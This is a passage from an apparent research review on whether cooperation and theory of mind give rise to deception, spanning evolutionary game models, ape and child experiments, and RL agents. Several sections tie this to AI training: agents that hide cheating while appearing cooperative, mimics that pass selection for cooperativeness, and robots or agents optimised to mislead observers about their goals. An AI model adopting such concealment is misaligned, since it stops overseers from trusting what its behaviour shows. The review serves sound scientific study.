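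The model strongly supports the claim that conditional cooperation can give deceivers an advantage. It provides weaker support for the claim that deception will persist, because that depends on how quickly deception becomes less effective as it becomes more common. McNally and Jackson chose the rule for q for its simplicity and did not estimate it from animal data.

### A comparison of 24 primate species

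If deceivers and cooperators can coexist, each new form of cooperation gives deceivers something else to exploit. McNally and Jackson therefore predicted that primates with more kinds of cooperative behaviour would deceive more often. They scored 24 species from 0 to 3 for cooperation, with one point each for forming coalitions, sharing food and helping to care for others' young. They took their records of deception from Byrne and Whiten's 1990 catalogue of incidents that primate researchers had witnessed, and from later publications. The sample contained 3 prosimians, 7 New World monkeys, 10 Old World monkeys and 4 apes.

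They then estimated how the logarithm of one plus the deception rate varied with the cooperation score. They accounted for evolutionary relatedness, because closely related species are not independent pieces of evidence. They also controlled for the neocortex ratio (the size of the neocortex relative to the rest of the brain) and for the number of papers published on each species, because heavily studied animals have more chances to be seen deceiving.

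More cooperative species had higher rates of recorded deception. For free-ranging animals, the coefficient on the cooperation score was 0.96 (standard error 0.34, p = 0.010). Adding observations of captive animals lowered it to 0.72 (p = 0.005). The neocortex ratio had no significant effect in either analysis (p = 0.20 and p = 0.93), although earlier work had linked deception to neocortex size. Replacing the ratio with the neocortex's absolute volume barely changed the results.

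McNally and Jackson describe this as initial support for their hypothesis and warn that it is not an authoritative test. Almost all the deception records are anecdotes, so they depend on what observers happened to notice and how they interpreted it. The cooperation score is also crude, since it records only whether a behaviour occurs in a species, not how often.

The comparison also fits the model loosely. In the model, deceivers hide their failure to cooperate, but the catalogue covers all tactical deception, including tricks over food or mates. Caring for a relative's young earns a point for cooperation, even though it may not depend on the relative returning the favour. Species whose members spend more time interacting at close quarters might score higher on both measures simply because they have more opportunities to cooperate and deceive. The same paper also predicts that deception should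 be more frequent where cooperation requires a greater sacrifice. A better test would use that prediction and systematically record both deception and the size of the sacrifice.

### Cooperators who watch for cheats

McNally and Jackson treat the recognition of cheats as a fixed probability or a simple function of their numbers. A cooperator with a theory of mind might do much better. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, modelled one, which they call the Bayesian Reciprocator. It values its own payoff R_i, plus each other player's payoff R_j multiplied by B_ij, its degree of belief that the other player has the same values as itself:

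U_i = R_i + Σ B_ij R_j, summed over the other players.

Suppose Bob can pay 1 to give Alice 3. If he is 90% confident that she is a reciprocator like him, the gift is worth 2.7 to him, so he gives it. If he is 20% confident, it is worth 0.6, so he keeps his money. He updates his confidence after each of her choices, taking into account what she believed when she made it. If Alice refuses to help just after Bob has refused her, she may be selfish or reciprocating, so her refusal counts less against her than an unprovoked one would.

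In simulated evolution against purely selfish and purely altruistic players, the Bayesian Reciprocator became the most common type when each pair interacted at least three times. In nine-round games, it remained the most common until the error rate in players' actions reached about 30%. In this model, theory of mind evolves because it supports cooperation, without an arms race in cheating. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also argue that the reciprocator's behaviour is a signal nobody can fake without adopting it, because an impostor would soon reveal itself by defecting.

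That argument works only if others see the defection. The tournaments included selfish players and random misperceptions, but no player that could conceal what it had done, as McNally and Jackson's deceiver does. When players met only once and had to judge each other by how they treated third parties, selfish players won as soon as 7.5% of observations were wrong, even though the errors were accidental. A deceiver would cause such errors deliberately, when they helped it most. The reciprocator's ability to work out what Alice will conclude from an action would be equally useful to a selfish player choosing which actions to let her see.

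Concealment can also make a population look cooperative when few of its members cooperate by default. In *The problem of opportunity*, Goodman (2023) began with players who cooperated with cooperators and punished defectors at a loss to themselves. Nearly all players and interactions were cooperative. He then added mimics, who cheated partners they could fool and cooperated with partners who would detect them. Across 100,000 generations, a median of 82% of actions were cooperative, yet players who defected by default outnumbered those who cooperated by default. When a further mutation let some mimics cheat without detection, the median fell to 60% and default cooperators almost vanished.

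Goodman's model leaves out reputation, memory and choice of partner, all of which would make it harder for mimics to succeed. It still shows why a high rate of cooperation is poor evidence of a propensity to cooperate. Many of his players cooperated only because they had no opportunity to cheat, and an observer counting cooperative acts could not have distinguished them from the rest.

### Which orders of theory of mind evolve

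Other models let the depth of reasoning evolve. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, compared players with five orders of theory of mind. A zero-order player attributes no beliefs to its opponent and tracks only how often the opponent makes each choice. A first-order player assumes its opponent is zero-order and works out what that opponent expects. A second-order player tries to work out which of these two types its opponent is, and so on up to the fourth order.

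The players met in two repeated games. One was hide and seek, a zero-sum game in which the seeker wins by choosing the same place as the hider. A zero-order seeker who notices that the hider favours the barn will look in the barn. A first-order hider expects this and goes to the attic. Over many rounds, zero-order players were almost always wrong about what first-order players would do next. This meets the behavioural definition of deception because the hider's earlier choices give the seeker a false expectation, and the hider profits from it.

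The other game was battle of the sexes, in which two people want to go out together but prefer different places. Devaine and colleagues call it cooperative, but it is mixed-motive, because each player would like the other to give way. In this game a partner's sophistication was harmless or even helpful, and both players usually predicted each other well. The exceptions were pairs of zero-order players and pairs of first-order players, who failed to coordinate. Pairs of second-order players avoided this problem because one came to treat its partner as zero-order while the other treated its partner as first-order, which kept them from both insisting or both giving way.

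The two games selected for different depths of reasoning. When players competed, the lower orders died out in turn until only fourth-order players, the most sophisticated available, were left. When they played battle of the sexes, zero-order players disappeared and the population settled into a mixture of first- and second-order players. The model imposed no fitness penalty on deeper reasoning, but reasoning beyond the second order brought no further benefit with a partner who was also trying to coordinate.

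On this evidence, a need to coordinate selects for enough theory of mind to fool a naive opponent, but less than competition does. Agents that evolved to cooperate could exploit players who only track the frequency of an opponent's moves, but would lose to agents that evolved to compete. Devaine and colleagues also report that their players chose the selfish option in the Prisoner's Dilemma whatever their order of theory of mind, so deeper reasoning about others did not by itself make them less selfish.

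*Evolution of a theory of mind* (Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues, 2024) studies the Centipede Game, a mixed-motive game in which two players take turns either to pass or to end the game by taking 80% of a pot of money, leaving the rest to the other player. The pot starts at 0.5 and doubles with every pass. In a four-step game, taking at the first step gives the players 0.4 and 0.1, while taking at the fourth gives 3.2 and 0.8. Both players do better if they wait, but each wants to take just before the other does. Perfectly rational players who reason backwards from the end would take at the first step, but in experiments most people stop between a third and two-thirds of the way through.

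Each simulated player had a belief about when others would take, and applied a certain number of reasoning steps to it. It assumed that its opponent held the same belief but reasoned one step less. When Lenaerts and colleagues fitted the model to experimental data, the most common depth was two steps, although players could use up to four without penalty. The players also evolved to be optimistic, expecting others to wait longer than they did. This false belief prolonged the game, which benefited both players. A population can therefore evolve useful false beliefs without any deceivers.

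The result depends on how players reason. Lenaerts and colleagues tried three reasoning procedures, and two of them favoured either no reasoning or a single step of reasoning. When the pot stayed the same size, so that waiting created nothing extra to share, players who did not reason about others became the most common and took the money as early as possible.

This is compatible with the finding that competition favours deep reasoning, because the two games differ in how much a player gains by predicting the other. In hide and seek, no hiding place is good in itself, so success depends on guessing the other player's choice. With a fixed pot, taking early works well whatever the other player is thinking. Lenaerts and colleagues cite Qi and Vul's related finding that uncertainty in the game favours players with a theory of mind. De Weerd and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about bargaining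 in *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (2022). Whether a game is cooperative or competitive may therefore matter less for mind-reading than whether a player can succeed without predicting anyone.

### One ability with two uses

dos Santos and West (2018), in *The coevolution of cooperation and cognition in humans*, ask how cooperation and intelligence could evolve together when intelligence helps a group to produce more but also helps its owner to take more than a fair share. In their model, individuals in groups of n may pay to contribute to a common good, and may separately pay d to develop better cognition. Cognition can make contributions more productive. It can also let an individual manipulate its partners, in which case its share of the good is multiplied by (1 + gy₀)/(1 + gy). Here y₀ is the individual's own level of cognition, y is the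 group's average, and g is the strength of exploitation.

If everyone is equally clever, this fraction equals 1 and nobody gains from manipulation. But an individual with less cognition than its neighbours receives a smaller share, so nobody can safely give up the ability. High intelligence can therefore persist as a burden on everyone, even if it adds nothing to what the group produces.

Cooperation has to come first, since without it there is nothing to share or steal. Relatedness then affects which use of intelligence selection favours. If R is an individual's average relatedness to its group, including itself, and B is the benefit each member receives from the common good, the model's fitness equation implies that selection on cognition has three parts:

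(1 − R)·gB/(1 + gy) + R·(the increase in B when the group's cognition rises) − d.

The first part is the gain from exploiting others, and the second is the gain from producing more. As R approaches 1, the group members' interests align, much as in a common-payoff game, so the gain from exploitation disappears and the gain from producing more reaches its maximum. Dos Santos and West therefore find that higher relatedness always hinders the evolution of cognition that serves only to exploit.

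Suppose that a group of close relatives evolves high cognition only because it makes them productive, and that they later find themselves among unrelated individuals who lack it. They can exploit them at once, because in the model the same trait is used for both production and exploitation. Researchers who train agents to cooperate worry about this possibility, but dos Santos and West did not set out to demonstrate it. Their model assumes that cognition that evolved for joint production is also good for manipulation, so it could not have shown otherwise.

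### Selecting deceivers and training cooperators

In McNally and Jackson's model, each individual has one strategy for life, so no cooperator learns to deceive. Deceivers become more common because they leave more offspring. When the share of cooperators falls from 100% to 68%, the remaining cooperators are no better at deceiving than their ancestors were.

The model is still relevant to training because reinforcement learning works like selection among a single agent's behaviours. If an agent in a mixed-motive game sometimes stumbles on a way to cheat without its partner noticing, and this earns more reward than cooperating, training will strengthen it. The invasion condition therefore suggests roughly that deception is to be expected when partners reward apparent cooperation and hiding the cheating takes little effort and usually works.

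Common-payoff training removes this incentive. If both players received the sum of their two payoffs, each act of cooperation would add b − c to their shared reward. A player who secretly withheld cooperation would lose that amount, plus a further d for the disguise, so such games do not select for deceivers. An agent trained in one might still develop abilities it could later use to deceive, but McNally and Jackson's result is not evidence for or against this.

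Selecting among trained agents resembles biological evolution more closely. A developer might train many agents and keep those that appear most cooperative. Goodman's mimics would pass that test whenever they believed their partner could catch them.

The evolving networks come closer to showing that an agent can reuse cooperative skill. A false cooperator could inherit memory nodes that first spread because they helped its ancestors reciprocate, and changing a few connections might turn a reciprocator into a false cooperator. To test this, researchers would need to evolve networks in a game where cheating is never advantageous, then change the payoffs so that it is, and count the generations until false cooperators appear. They would compare these networks with others of the same size that had evolved on a solitary task.

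The models with an explicit theory of mind have the opposite weakness, since they assume that players can reuse their reasoning in a new game. Devaine and colleagues' players apply the same reasoning to any table of payoffs, so a second-order player taken from battle of the sexes would play hide and seek at full strength in its first game. A chimpanzee or a neural network might not. Much of the evolutionary game theory of cooperation is at best neutral on whether players attribute beliefs and intentions to each other, according to *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*.

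McNally and Jackson's model offers a precise way to state what would count as transfer from cooperation to deception. In the model, d is how much a player loses by deceiving and q is how often deception succeeds, and a player's history affects neither. If cooperative practice teaches an agent to deceive, an agent with that practice should have a lower d or a higher q than one without it when both face the same opponents. The opponents' history matters too, because cooperative practice might also make them better at noticing when a partner's words and actions don't match, which would lower q for anyone trying to deceive them.

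## Experiments with animals and children

The evolutionary models with an explicit theory of mind assume that a player can use its understanding of others in any game. Experimenters can test this by giving an animal the same kind of problem with a helper and with a rival. With children, they can go further and teach some of them about minds, then see whether those children start to lie.

### Helpers and rivals

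Hare and Tomasello (2004), in *Chimpanzees are more skilful in competitive than in cooperative cognitive tasks*, found that chimpanzees did better on two kinds of problem when they were competing. In one, the object-choice task, an experimenter hides food in one of several containers and the chimpanzee may choose only one. When a cooperative human pointed at the right container, the chimpanzees did no better than chance. When a competitive human tried and failed to reach the same container, the chimpanzees knew where the food was, although in both cases they saw an arm stretched towards it.

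A reach has an obvious purpose, but a point is useful only to an animal that realises the human is trying to help. In *Apes’ and children’s understanding of cooperative and competitive motives*, Herrmann and Tomasello (2006) therefore tested ten chimpanzees and two bonobos with two gestures that were both directed at the ape. One experimenter gave the ape food, then pointed at the container that held food and said "Look here". Another took food away, then held her palm out towards the container that held food and told the ape not to take that one. The apes found the food in 69% of trials after the prohibition but only 56% after the helpful point, which was not reliably better than guessing. Children of 18 months showed the same pattern, while children of 24 months did better with the helpful point.

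Herrmann and Tomasello conclude that apes can work out what a rival wants but do not understand that somebody might want to inform them. If so, apes have social knowledge that they can use in one setting but not another, a possibility that the models rule out by assumption.

MacLean and Hare (2015), in *Bonobos and chimpanzees exploit helpful but not prohibitive gestures*, found the opposite with 20 chimpanzees and 20 bonobos. The experimenter put two pieces of banana in plain view and pointed at one. He had earlier shared food with half the apes, and they could have the piece he pointed at. He had snatched food away from the other half, and they could have only the piece he did not point at. The apes chose correctly 69% of the time with the helpful experimenter but only 42% with the competitor, which is worse than chance.

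The two experiments required different responses to a rival. Herrmann and Tomasello's apes got the food by going where the rival's arm pointed, while MacLean and Hare's had to go to the other side. An ape simply drawn towards whatever a human indicates would pass the first test and fail the second. This can't fully explain the results, because such an ape would also have followed the helpful point in Herrmann and Tomasello's experiment. But their experimenter stood almost a metre from the container, whereas MacLean and Hare's held his fingers about five centimetres from the banana. Most of MacLean and Hare's apes had also taken part in earlier studies with helpful gestures.

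Apes' advantage in competition therefore seems to depend on the task. It is clearest when a rival reveals where food is by trying to get or protect it. MacLean and Hare's apes sometimes looked where the experimenter pointed and still chose wrongly, so an ape can follow a gesture without understanding why someone made it.

### Hiding from a competitor

Deceiving a rival takes more than understanding it. In *Chimpanzees deceive a human competitor by hiding* (Hare, Call and Tomasello, 2006), eight chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo could approach food on either side of a booth where a human sat. If he saw one coming, he pulled the food out of reach. The experimenters varied what he could see. In some trials he faced the food on one side with his back to the other, and in others he turned his face to one side and his chest to the other. In other trials he looked straight ahead, with an opaque barrier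 on one side and a transparent one on the other.

On average, the chimpanzees took the less visible route in 67% to 81% of their approaches, depending on the condition. Seven of the eight hid more often than chance overall. In each condition, at least five of them hid the first time they approached, and they did not hide more as a session went on. In three of the six conditions, the human removed the food whichever route the chimpanzees took, so they can't have learned to hide from success in those trials.

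In some trials, the chimpanzees also took a roundabout route, walking away from the food as if they had lost interest and then returning out of the human's sight. They did this in about 15% of trials in the first two tests, but never in the matching trials when the human had left the room, or in the third test, where barriers already hid their first steps. Hare and colleagues suggest that the chimpanzees were trying to conceal that they were hiding their approach.

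Sceptics have a simpler explanation for some of this behaviour. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002), in *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, repeated an earlier experiment in which chimpanzees took more of the food that a rival could not see. The researchers got the same result, but proposed that chimpanzees facing a competitor just prefer to eat near a barrier. Hare and colleagues tested this idea by offering chimpanzees a large barrier and a small one, neither of which hid anything. They did not prefer the large one, even though they got food for choosing it.

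Chimpanzees might instead avoid seeing a rival's face, without thinking about what the rival sees. To test this, the experimenters placed a solid barrier on one side and two half-sized ones on the other. A chimpanzee could avoid seeing the human's face on either side, but only the solid barrier hid the animal's approach. The chimpanzees chose that side in 77% of approaches. The result with the transparent barrier was weaker, because two animals avoided the opaque barrier even when nobody was there.

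Together, these experiments are good evidence that chimpanzees understand what a rival can see and use that understanding against it. They are weaker evidence of deception in the full sense, because hiding keeps a rival ignorant without necessarily giving it a false belief. The roundabout route comes closer to full deception, since a human who saw the chimpanzee leave might conclude that it had given up.

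Some primates conceal things with less understanding than this. Overduin-de Vries, Spruijt and colleagues (2015) report in *Tactical deception to hide sexual behaviour* that macaques mating in secret keep their distance from others rather than staying out of sight. This often works, but it would fail whenever a distant rival had a clear view.

### When a helper becomes a rival

A much older experiment is close to the case that matters for training, in which an agent learns to cooperate and then its incentives change. As Hare and colleagues describe it, Woodruff and Premack (1979) trained four chimpanzees to show humans where food was hidden. The researchers then introduced two new people, one who shared the food he found and one who wore a mask and kept it all. A chimpanzee that understood the effect of its signals could have stopped helping the masked man almost at once. Only two of the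 four learned to withhold the information, and they needed dozens of trials.

These chimpanzees had practised telling people where food was, yet they were slow to use that skill selectively, let alone to mislead. The experiment had no comparison group without the cooperative training, so it can't show whether the training slowed them down. They may have been slow because they found it hard to control their signals or to learn what the mask meant.

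Hare and colleagues' own chimpanzees adapted much faster. Their keepers almost always shared food with them, so a competitive human was new to them. Even so, seven of the eight learned, after an average of 13 trials, to hold back from food he was guarding. Hiding may come more easily to a chimpanzee than sending or suppressing a signal, because chimpanzees compete for food in sight of each other every day. If so, cooperative experience did not prevent deception, but the skill these animals used probably came from competing.

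### Comparing species

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, compared 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. All took the same tests of physical skills (space, quantity and cause) and social skills (learning by watching, communication and theory of mind). Children and chimpanzees both scored about 68% on the physical tests, and orangutans scored 59%. On the social tests, the children scored 74%, about twice as high as either ape species.

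Herrmann and colleagues use this result to argue against the idea that humans are simply more intelligent overall. They think human children develop social skills early because they need them to learn from the people around them. This fits the accounts that put cooperation first, but the design of the tests makes the fit less close than it may seem. A human tested every participant, so only the children were dealing with their own species. One of the communication tests asked participants to find a reward from a helpful cue, a kind of task apes often fail. The theory-of-mind tests covered only following someone's gaze and recognising what someone was trying to do. None of the tests measured how well apes hide from a rival or whether they understand false beliefs.

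Results from other species also raise doubts about what the theory-of-mind tests measure. In *The lemur baseline*, lemurs took the same battery and scored as well as monkeys, and better than apes, on its theory-of-mind scale. Lemurs seem unlikely to understand minds better than chimpanzees do. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* lists reports of macaques, chimpanzees and orangutans passing versions of the false-belief test, although researchers still dispute whether any animal other than humans has a theory of mind.

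The clearest difference between apes and children may be motivation. In *Cooperative activities in young children and chimpanzees*, an adult stopped in the middle of a joint activity. Toddlers tried to get the adult to start again, but the chimpanzees never did. Burkart and colleagues' cooperative-breeding hypothesis would predict this difference.

#### Brain size, group size and deception

If the demands of group life drove the evolution of theory of mind, species that live in larger groups should have more of it. In *Reading wild minds*, Devaine, San-Galli and colleagues (2017) tested this with 39 animals from seven species, from lemurs to chimpanzees. They chose species in which brain volume and group size were not closely linked, to separate their effects. The animals played hide and seek with a familiar keeper, who hid a piece of fruit in one hand as a computer program instructed. One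 program favoured one hand. Two others were the zero-order and first-order players from the researchers' evolutionary models, which predicted where the animal would look and had the keeper hide the fruit in the other hand.

The researchers then asked which learning rule best explained each animal's choices. The estimated probability that a species used a rule involving some kind of theory of mind ranged from 0.25 for mangabeys to 0.81 for chimpanzees. It rose with brain volume (r = 0.75) but had no significant relationship with group size (r = −0.22). These results support Byrne's point that group size doesn't predict which species can reason about minds. They also suggest that theory of mind depends on general intelligence, although the study tested only about five animals from each of seven species.

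The apes' rule was simple. They seemed to learn how their own choices affected the keeper's next move, without working out what he believed. They also played as though the keeper wanted them to find the fruit, so they kept returning to the same hand to coordinate with him. The programs exploited this, and species with larger brains lost more often. Devaine and colleagues suggest that the apes misread the game because these keepers fed them every day. An agent can therefore have a fairly good model of how another will respond and still be wrong about whether the other is a partner or an opponent.

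Other comparisons across species have had mixed results. Byrne and Corp (2004), in *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates*, found that primates with larger neocortices deceive more often. This fits the Machiavellian account, though McNally and Jackson's comparison did not support the relationship. In *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, DeCasien and colleagues (2017) challenged the account's earlier step, from social life to larger brains. If finding fruit favoured larger brains, the ability to deceive could be a by-product of solving physical problems.

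Tolerance may matter in addition to brain size. Bonobos are more tolerant of one another than chimpanzees are. Herrmann, Hare and colleagues found in *Differences in the cognitive skills of bonobos and chimpanzees* that bonobos did better on theory-of-mind tasks, while chimpanzees did better with tools. However, MacLean and Hare found no major difference between the two species in using human gestures. Species also differ in diet, brain size and social life all at once, so these comparisons can't show how a change in experience would affect an individual.

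### Teaching children about minds

Experiments with children can show this, because researchers can assign training at random. Ding, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, began with a game of hide and seek. A child hid a sweet under one of two cups while the experimenter's eyes were closed. The experimenter then asked where it was and always chose the cup the child pointed to, so the child could win only by lying. A child needed ten sweets to earn a favourite sticker. The researchers selected 42 children aged about three who told the truth in all ten rounds.

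The Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie* describes an experiment in which some children learned about mental states in six sessions, one every other day. For example, they opened a pencil box, found something else inside, and had to say what a person who had not looked would expect. A control group learned about physical concepts such as quantity. Afterwards, the children who had learned about mental states began to lie consistently. The control group was significantly less likely to lie, and the difference lasted for more than a month.

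This experiment is the strongest evidence so far that better social cognition can lead to deception. The lessons were about mistaken beliefs about boxes, with no mention of tricking anyone, but the children used what they learned to deceive in a game where they had something to gain. The control group received a similar amount of attention and practice, so a general improvement in thinking is a less likely cause.

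The children also learned to lie from playing the game. In *Advanced theory of mind and children’s prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024), both groups lied more as the researchers repeated the game, though the trained group stayed ahead. A child can also win without thinking about beliefs, by learning that pointing to the empty cup earns a sweet. Results from *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function* (Zhao, Shang and colleagues, 2021) suggest that many children do. At the start of that study, only 10% of the children passed a false-belief test, but on average the children lied in 4.55 of ten rounds. If only the children who passed had lied, the average could not have been higher than one.

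Ding and colleagues' experiment also leaves open whether the training made children more able to lie or more willing to. They describe the children as unable to lie before the training, which is plausible because the children lost a sweet every time they told the truth. But a three-year-old might also see that a lie would work and think it wrong, or assume that an adult wants a true answer. The game's single score reflects both ability and willingness, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

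Ding, Heyman and colleagues (2018) later tested the reverse effect by teaching children to deceive in hide and seek for four days. The children then did better on tests of theory of mind. Wang, Gao and Shao (2024), in *Earlier false belief understanding predicts later lie-telling behavior in preschool children*, consider this weaker evidence than the 2015 result. The researchers tested the children only one day after training ended, so the improvement may have been a short-lived effect of repeated practice. Still, the two experiments together resemble Xiao and colleagues' result with a language model, where training either skill improved the other.

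#### Older children and polite lies

Gao and colleagues studied a different kind of lie in 66 children aged nine and ten. Each child ranked possible presents and later received one of the worst, such as a bin bag or a piece of crumpled paper. The adult who had supposedly chosen it then asked whether the child liked it. The study included only children who had answered honestly the first time. Children scored one point for claiming to like the present and another for backing this up with a plausible explanation.

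For four weeks, one group had a weekly 40-minute lesson about stories involving misunderstandings, persuasion, double bluffs and jokes. The children discussed what each character thought, then wrote similar stories. The control group read and discussed stories about physical events. Two weeks and six months after the lessons, both groups took a test of advanced theory of mind, scored out of 8, and received another disappointing present.

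| Average score | Before | Two weeks after | Six months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind (0–8), taught about minds | 3.88 | 6.47 | 3.81 |
| Theory of mind (0–8), control | 3.88 | 3.52 | 4.12 |
| Polite lying (0–2), taught about minds | 0 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Polite lying (0–2), control | 0 | 0.21 | 0.44 |

The lessons had a large effect on theory of mind and a clear effect on lying, but both effects had disappeared by the six-month test. In lying, the control group had caught up slightly, while the trained group had declined. Four lessons are very little practice, and the children may have had few chances to use what they had learned.

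The lessons also overlapped more with deception than those for three-year-olds. The researchers removed a story about a white lie to avoid giving children the answer. But in one remaining story, a girl gets a friend off a swing by pretending the friend's mother wants her at home. In another, a rich beggar claims he can't afford food. The teacher also asked what a character could do or say to change someone else's mind. Children may therefore have learned something about lying itself.

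The size of the effect partly supports this. Among all the children, each extra point gained in theory of mind went with about 0.1 more on the lying scale. The trained group gained about 3 points more than the control group, which would account for a difference of 0.3 in lying, but the actual difference was 0.6. Imprecise tests could explain the gap, since they make such relationships look weaker than they are. The gap could also come from the stories, or from each group having a different teacher.

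A polite lie gives someone a false belief for that person's benefit, much like the finesse in Hanabi. The children in Gao and colleagues' experiment became better at creating false beliefs, or more ready to, but the experiment does not show that they became more willing to exploit anyone. Gao and colleagues also describe an experiment by Thiede and colleagues (2023) that increased children's empathy through training but found no increase in polite lies. Knowing what the giver will think seems to matter more for polite lies than sharing the giver's disappointment.

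### Skill and willingness outside the classroom

Without training, the relationship between theory of mind and lying is weak. Wang and colleagues cite two 2021 reviews that combined earlier studies and found average correlations of 0.17 and 0.23. These correlations mean that theory of mind accounts for about 3% to 5% of the variation in children's lying. One review found relationships of similar size for selfish and kind lies. Theory of mind was much more strongly linked to keeping up a lie than to telling one, as one would expect if it mainly affects skill.

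Studies that follow children over time can show whether understanding false beliefs comes before lying or after it. Wang and colleagues tested 104 children, aged four and a half on average, three times at four-month intervals. Children who better understood that other people can hold false beliefs at one test lied more at the next, with standardised coefficients of 0.24 and 0.26. Earlier lying did not predict later understanding of false beliefs. The analysis controlled for age, verbal ability, self-control and family background, but it could not rule out every other difference between the children as an explanation.

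Zhao and colleagues used the same intervals with 97 slightly younger children but found that understanding false beliefs did not predict later lying, while understanding that people want different things did. This result depends on very few children, since 91% passed the desire test at the start. Talwar and colleagues (2019) found no relationship in children aged four to six. The link may be easiest to see during the short period when some children have just begun to understand beliefs and others have not.

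Children also use the same understanding to lie for someone else. In *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children* (2023), Zhang, Wang and colleagues changed hide and seek so that the prizes went to an absent child. Three-year-olds lied in 1.66 of ten rounds on average, and five-year-olds in 6.70. After allowing for age, children lied more if they understood false beliefs better (r = 0.27) or were better at recognising what others felt (r = 0.29). A child who wants to help one person can thus have a reason to deceive another. An agent that learns to cooperate with teammates could likewise have a reason to deceive an outsider it meets later.

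A better theory of mind can also accompany more honest behaviour. Wang and colleagues cite reviews that link theory of mind to more helping, greater popularity and less aggression. *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* describes research by O'Connor and Evans in which preschoolers with a better theory of mind were less likely to cheat in a guessing game. Other studies of cheating have found the opposite, so the direction of the link probably depends on the child's reasons as well as ability.

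Children's stated intentions are not a very good measure of their willingness to lie. *The influence of mutually beneficial and self-beneficial situations on the lying behavior*, a 2025 study of four- and five-year-olds, notes that children often predict they will tell the truth when only they would gain from a lie, and then lie. Their predictions were more accurate when the lie would benefit both sides, since they had less reason to hide their intentions.

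Adults can differ greatly in their willingness to lie. Some tell the truth whatever the consequences for them and others lie whatever the reward, according to research cited in *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations*. *Adult theory of mind, cooperation, Machiavellianism* (Paal and Bereczkei, 2007) compared adults' skill at reading minds with their personalities. Better mind-readers tended to be more cooperative but not more Machiavellian, and Machiavellian people tended to be less cooperative. So people inclined to manipulate others do not seem to be especially good at understanding them. These findings are correlations, and cooperating may give people practice at reading minds, or understanding others better may make people more cooperative.

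### From cooperation to lying

The experiments with children trained either reasoning about mental states or deception itself. None trained cooperation, so they support only part of the path from cooperation to deception. If cooperating improves a child's understanding of beliefs, that improvement could make the child a better liar, at least for a while. Moll and Tomasello claim that cooperating does improve this understanding, but these experiments did not test that claim.

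Cooperative play might have some of the same effect as Gao and colleagues' lessons. The lessons consisted largely of talking about who knew what and why people misunderstood each other, and children who build or search for something together often have to sort out such misunderstandings. But a teacher who asks about beliefs in every lesson gives children far more concentrated practice than a game in which the subject comes up now and then. If a cooperative game raised theory of mind by one point on Gao and colleagues' scale, its effect on lying might be too small to detect with 66 children.

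A direct test could adapt Ding and colleagues' design. Three-year-olds who never lie in hide and seek would spend several weeks either solving puzzles alone or playing games in which one child knows where a toy is, another has to fetch it, and both win or lose together. Researchers would then see which group learned to lie sooner. Woodruff and Premack's chimpanzees were slow to learn to deceive, which is a reason not to assume that the cooperative group would learn sooner.

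## Agents trained from scratch by reinforcement learning

The children and chimpanzees in these experiments had years of social experience, so it is hard to say where their skills came from. Apart from what its designers build in, everything that an agent trained from scratch by reinforcement learning knows about other agents comes from its training. Researchers also write the agent's objective as a formula, so they can state more exactly how cooperation and deception could use the same knowledge.

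### One model of the observer, two objectives

Imagine a robot arm reaching for one of two bottles while a person guesses which one it will take. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, assume that the person expects efficient movement. The person's belief in a goal G is then proportional to

P(G) · exp(−C − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S)).

Here P(G) is the observer's belief in goal G before the robot moves, and C is the effort the robot has spent so far. V_G(Q) is the least effort needed to reach G from the robot's current position, and V_G(S) is the least effort needed from its starting point. The more effort the robot would have wasted if it had been heading for a goal all along, the less likely that goal seems. Suppose the path so far wastes no effort if the goal is bottle B but wastes 2 units if the goal is bottle A. An observer who initially considered both goals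 equally likely now gives A a probability of e⁻²/(1 + e⁻²), or about 12%.

A helpful robot chooses a path that keeps the observer's belief in its true goal as high as possible, while a deceptive robot keeps that belief as low as possible. When there are only two goals, each objective is the negative of the other.

In a smaller, invented example, a robot can move left, straight ahead or right, and an observer has learned how often robots make each move on the way to each goal.

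| Move | Probability if the goal is A | Probability if the goal is B | Observer's belief in A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| Straight on | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Right | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

The last column assumes that both goals were equally likely at first, so the figure for a left move is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.05). On its way to A, a helpful robot goes left, a deceptive one goes right, and a secretive one goes straight on. All three use the same table, so if cooperative training teaches an agent this table, the agent has the information to pick the misleading move.

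Dragan and colleagues showed 234 people clips of a moving disc and asked where it was going. Their model's paths misled viewers much more than a straight path did, and nearly as much as a professional animator's paths. Near the end of the model's path, though, 65% of viewers named the right goal.

Misleading the same person repeatedly is harder than misleading them once. If the robot always goes right on its way to A, an attentive observer will start to read a right turn as a sign of A, and the old table will no longer describe what the observer expects. Repetition instead makes a helpful robot's signals more reliable. Dragan and colleagues found that the best strategy for a single deception stopped working when the robot had to deceive repeatedly. They calculated that in a long contest with two goals, the robot should point to the wrong one at random, half the time. To keep deceiving someone,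 an agent therefore has to track their changing suspicions, and honest cooperation gives it little practice at that.

The argument also depends on how the agent stores its knowledge. Dragan and colleagues' robot has a model of the observer and a separate objective, so a programmer can reverse the objective without changing the model. A network trained by reinforcement learning may have learned only to go left for A and right for B. Like the rule-following animal in Whiten's comparison, it would then have to learn each deceptive move from scratch.

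### Sharing a goal or hiding it

Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained agents to reveal or conceal their goals without giving them any model of an observer. An agent called Alice knows which of two places holds a reward. A second agent, Bob, has to work it out by watching her. Alice's training maximises

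expected reward + β · I,

where I is the mutual information between her goal and her actions, a measure of how much anyone could learn about the goal from what she does. A positive β makes her open and a negative β makes her secretive.

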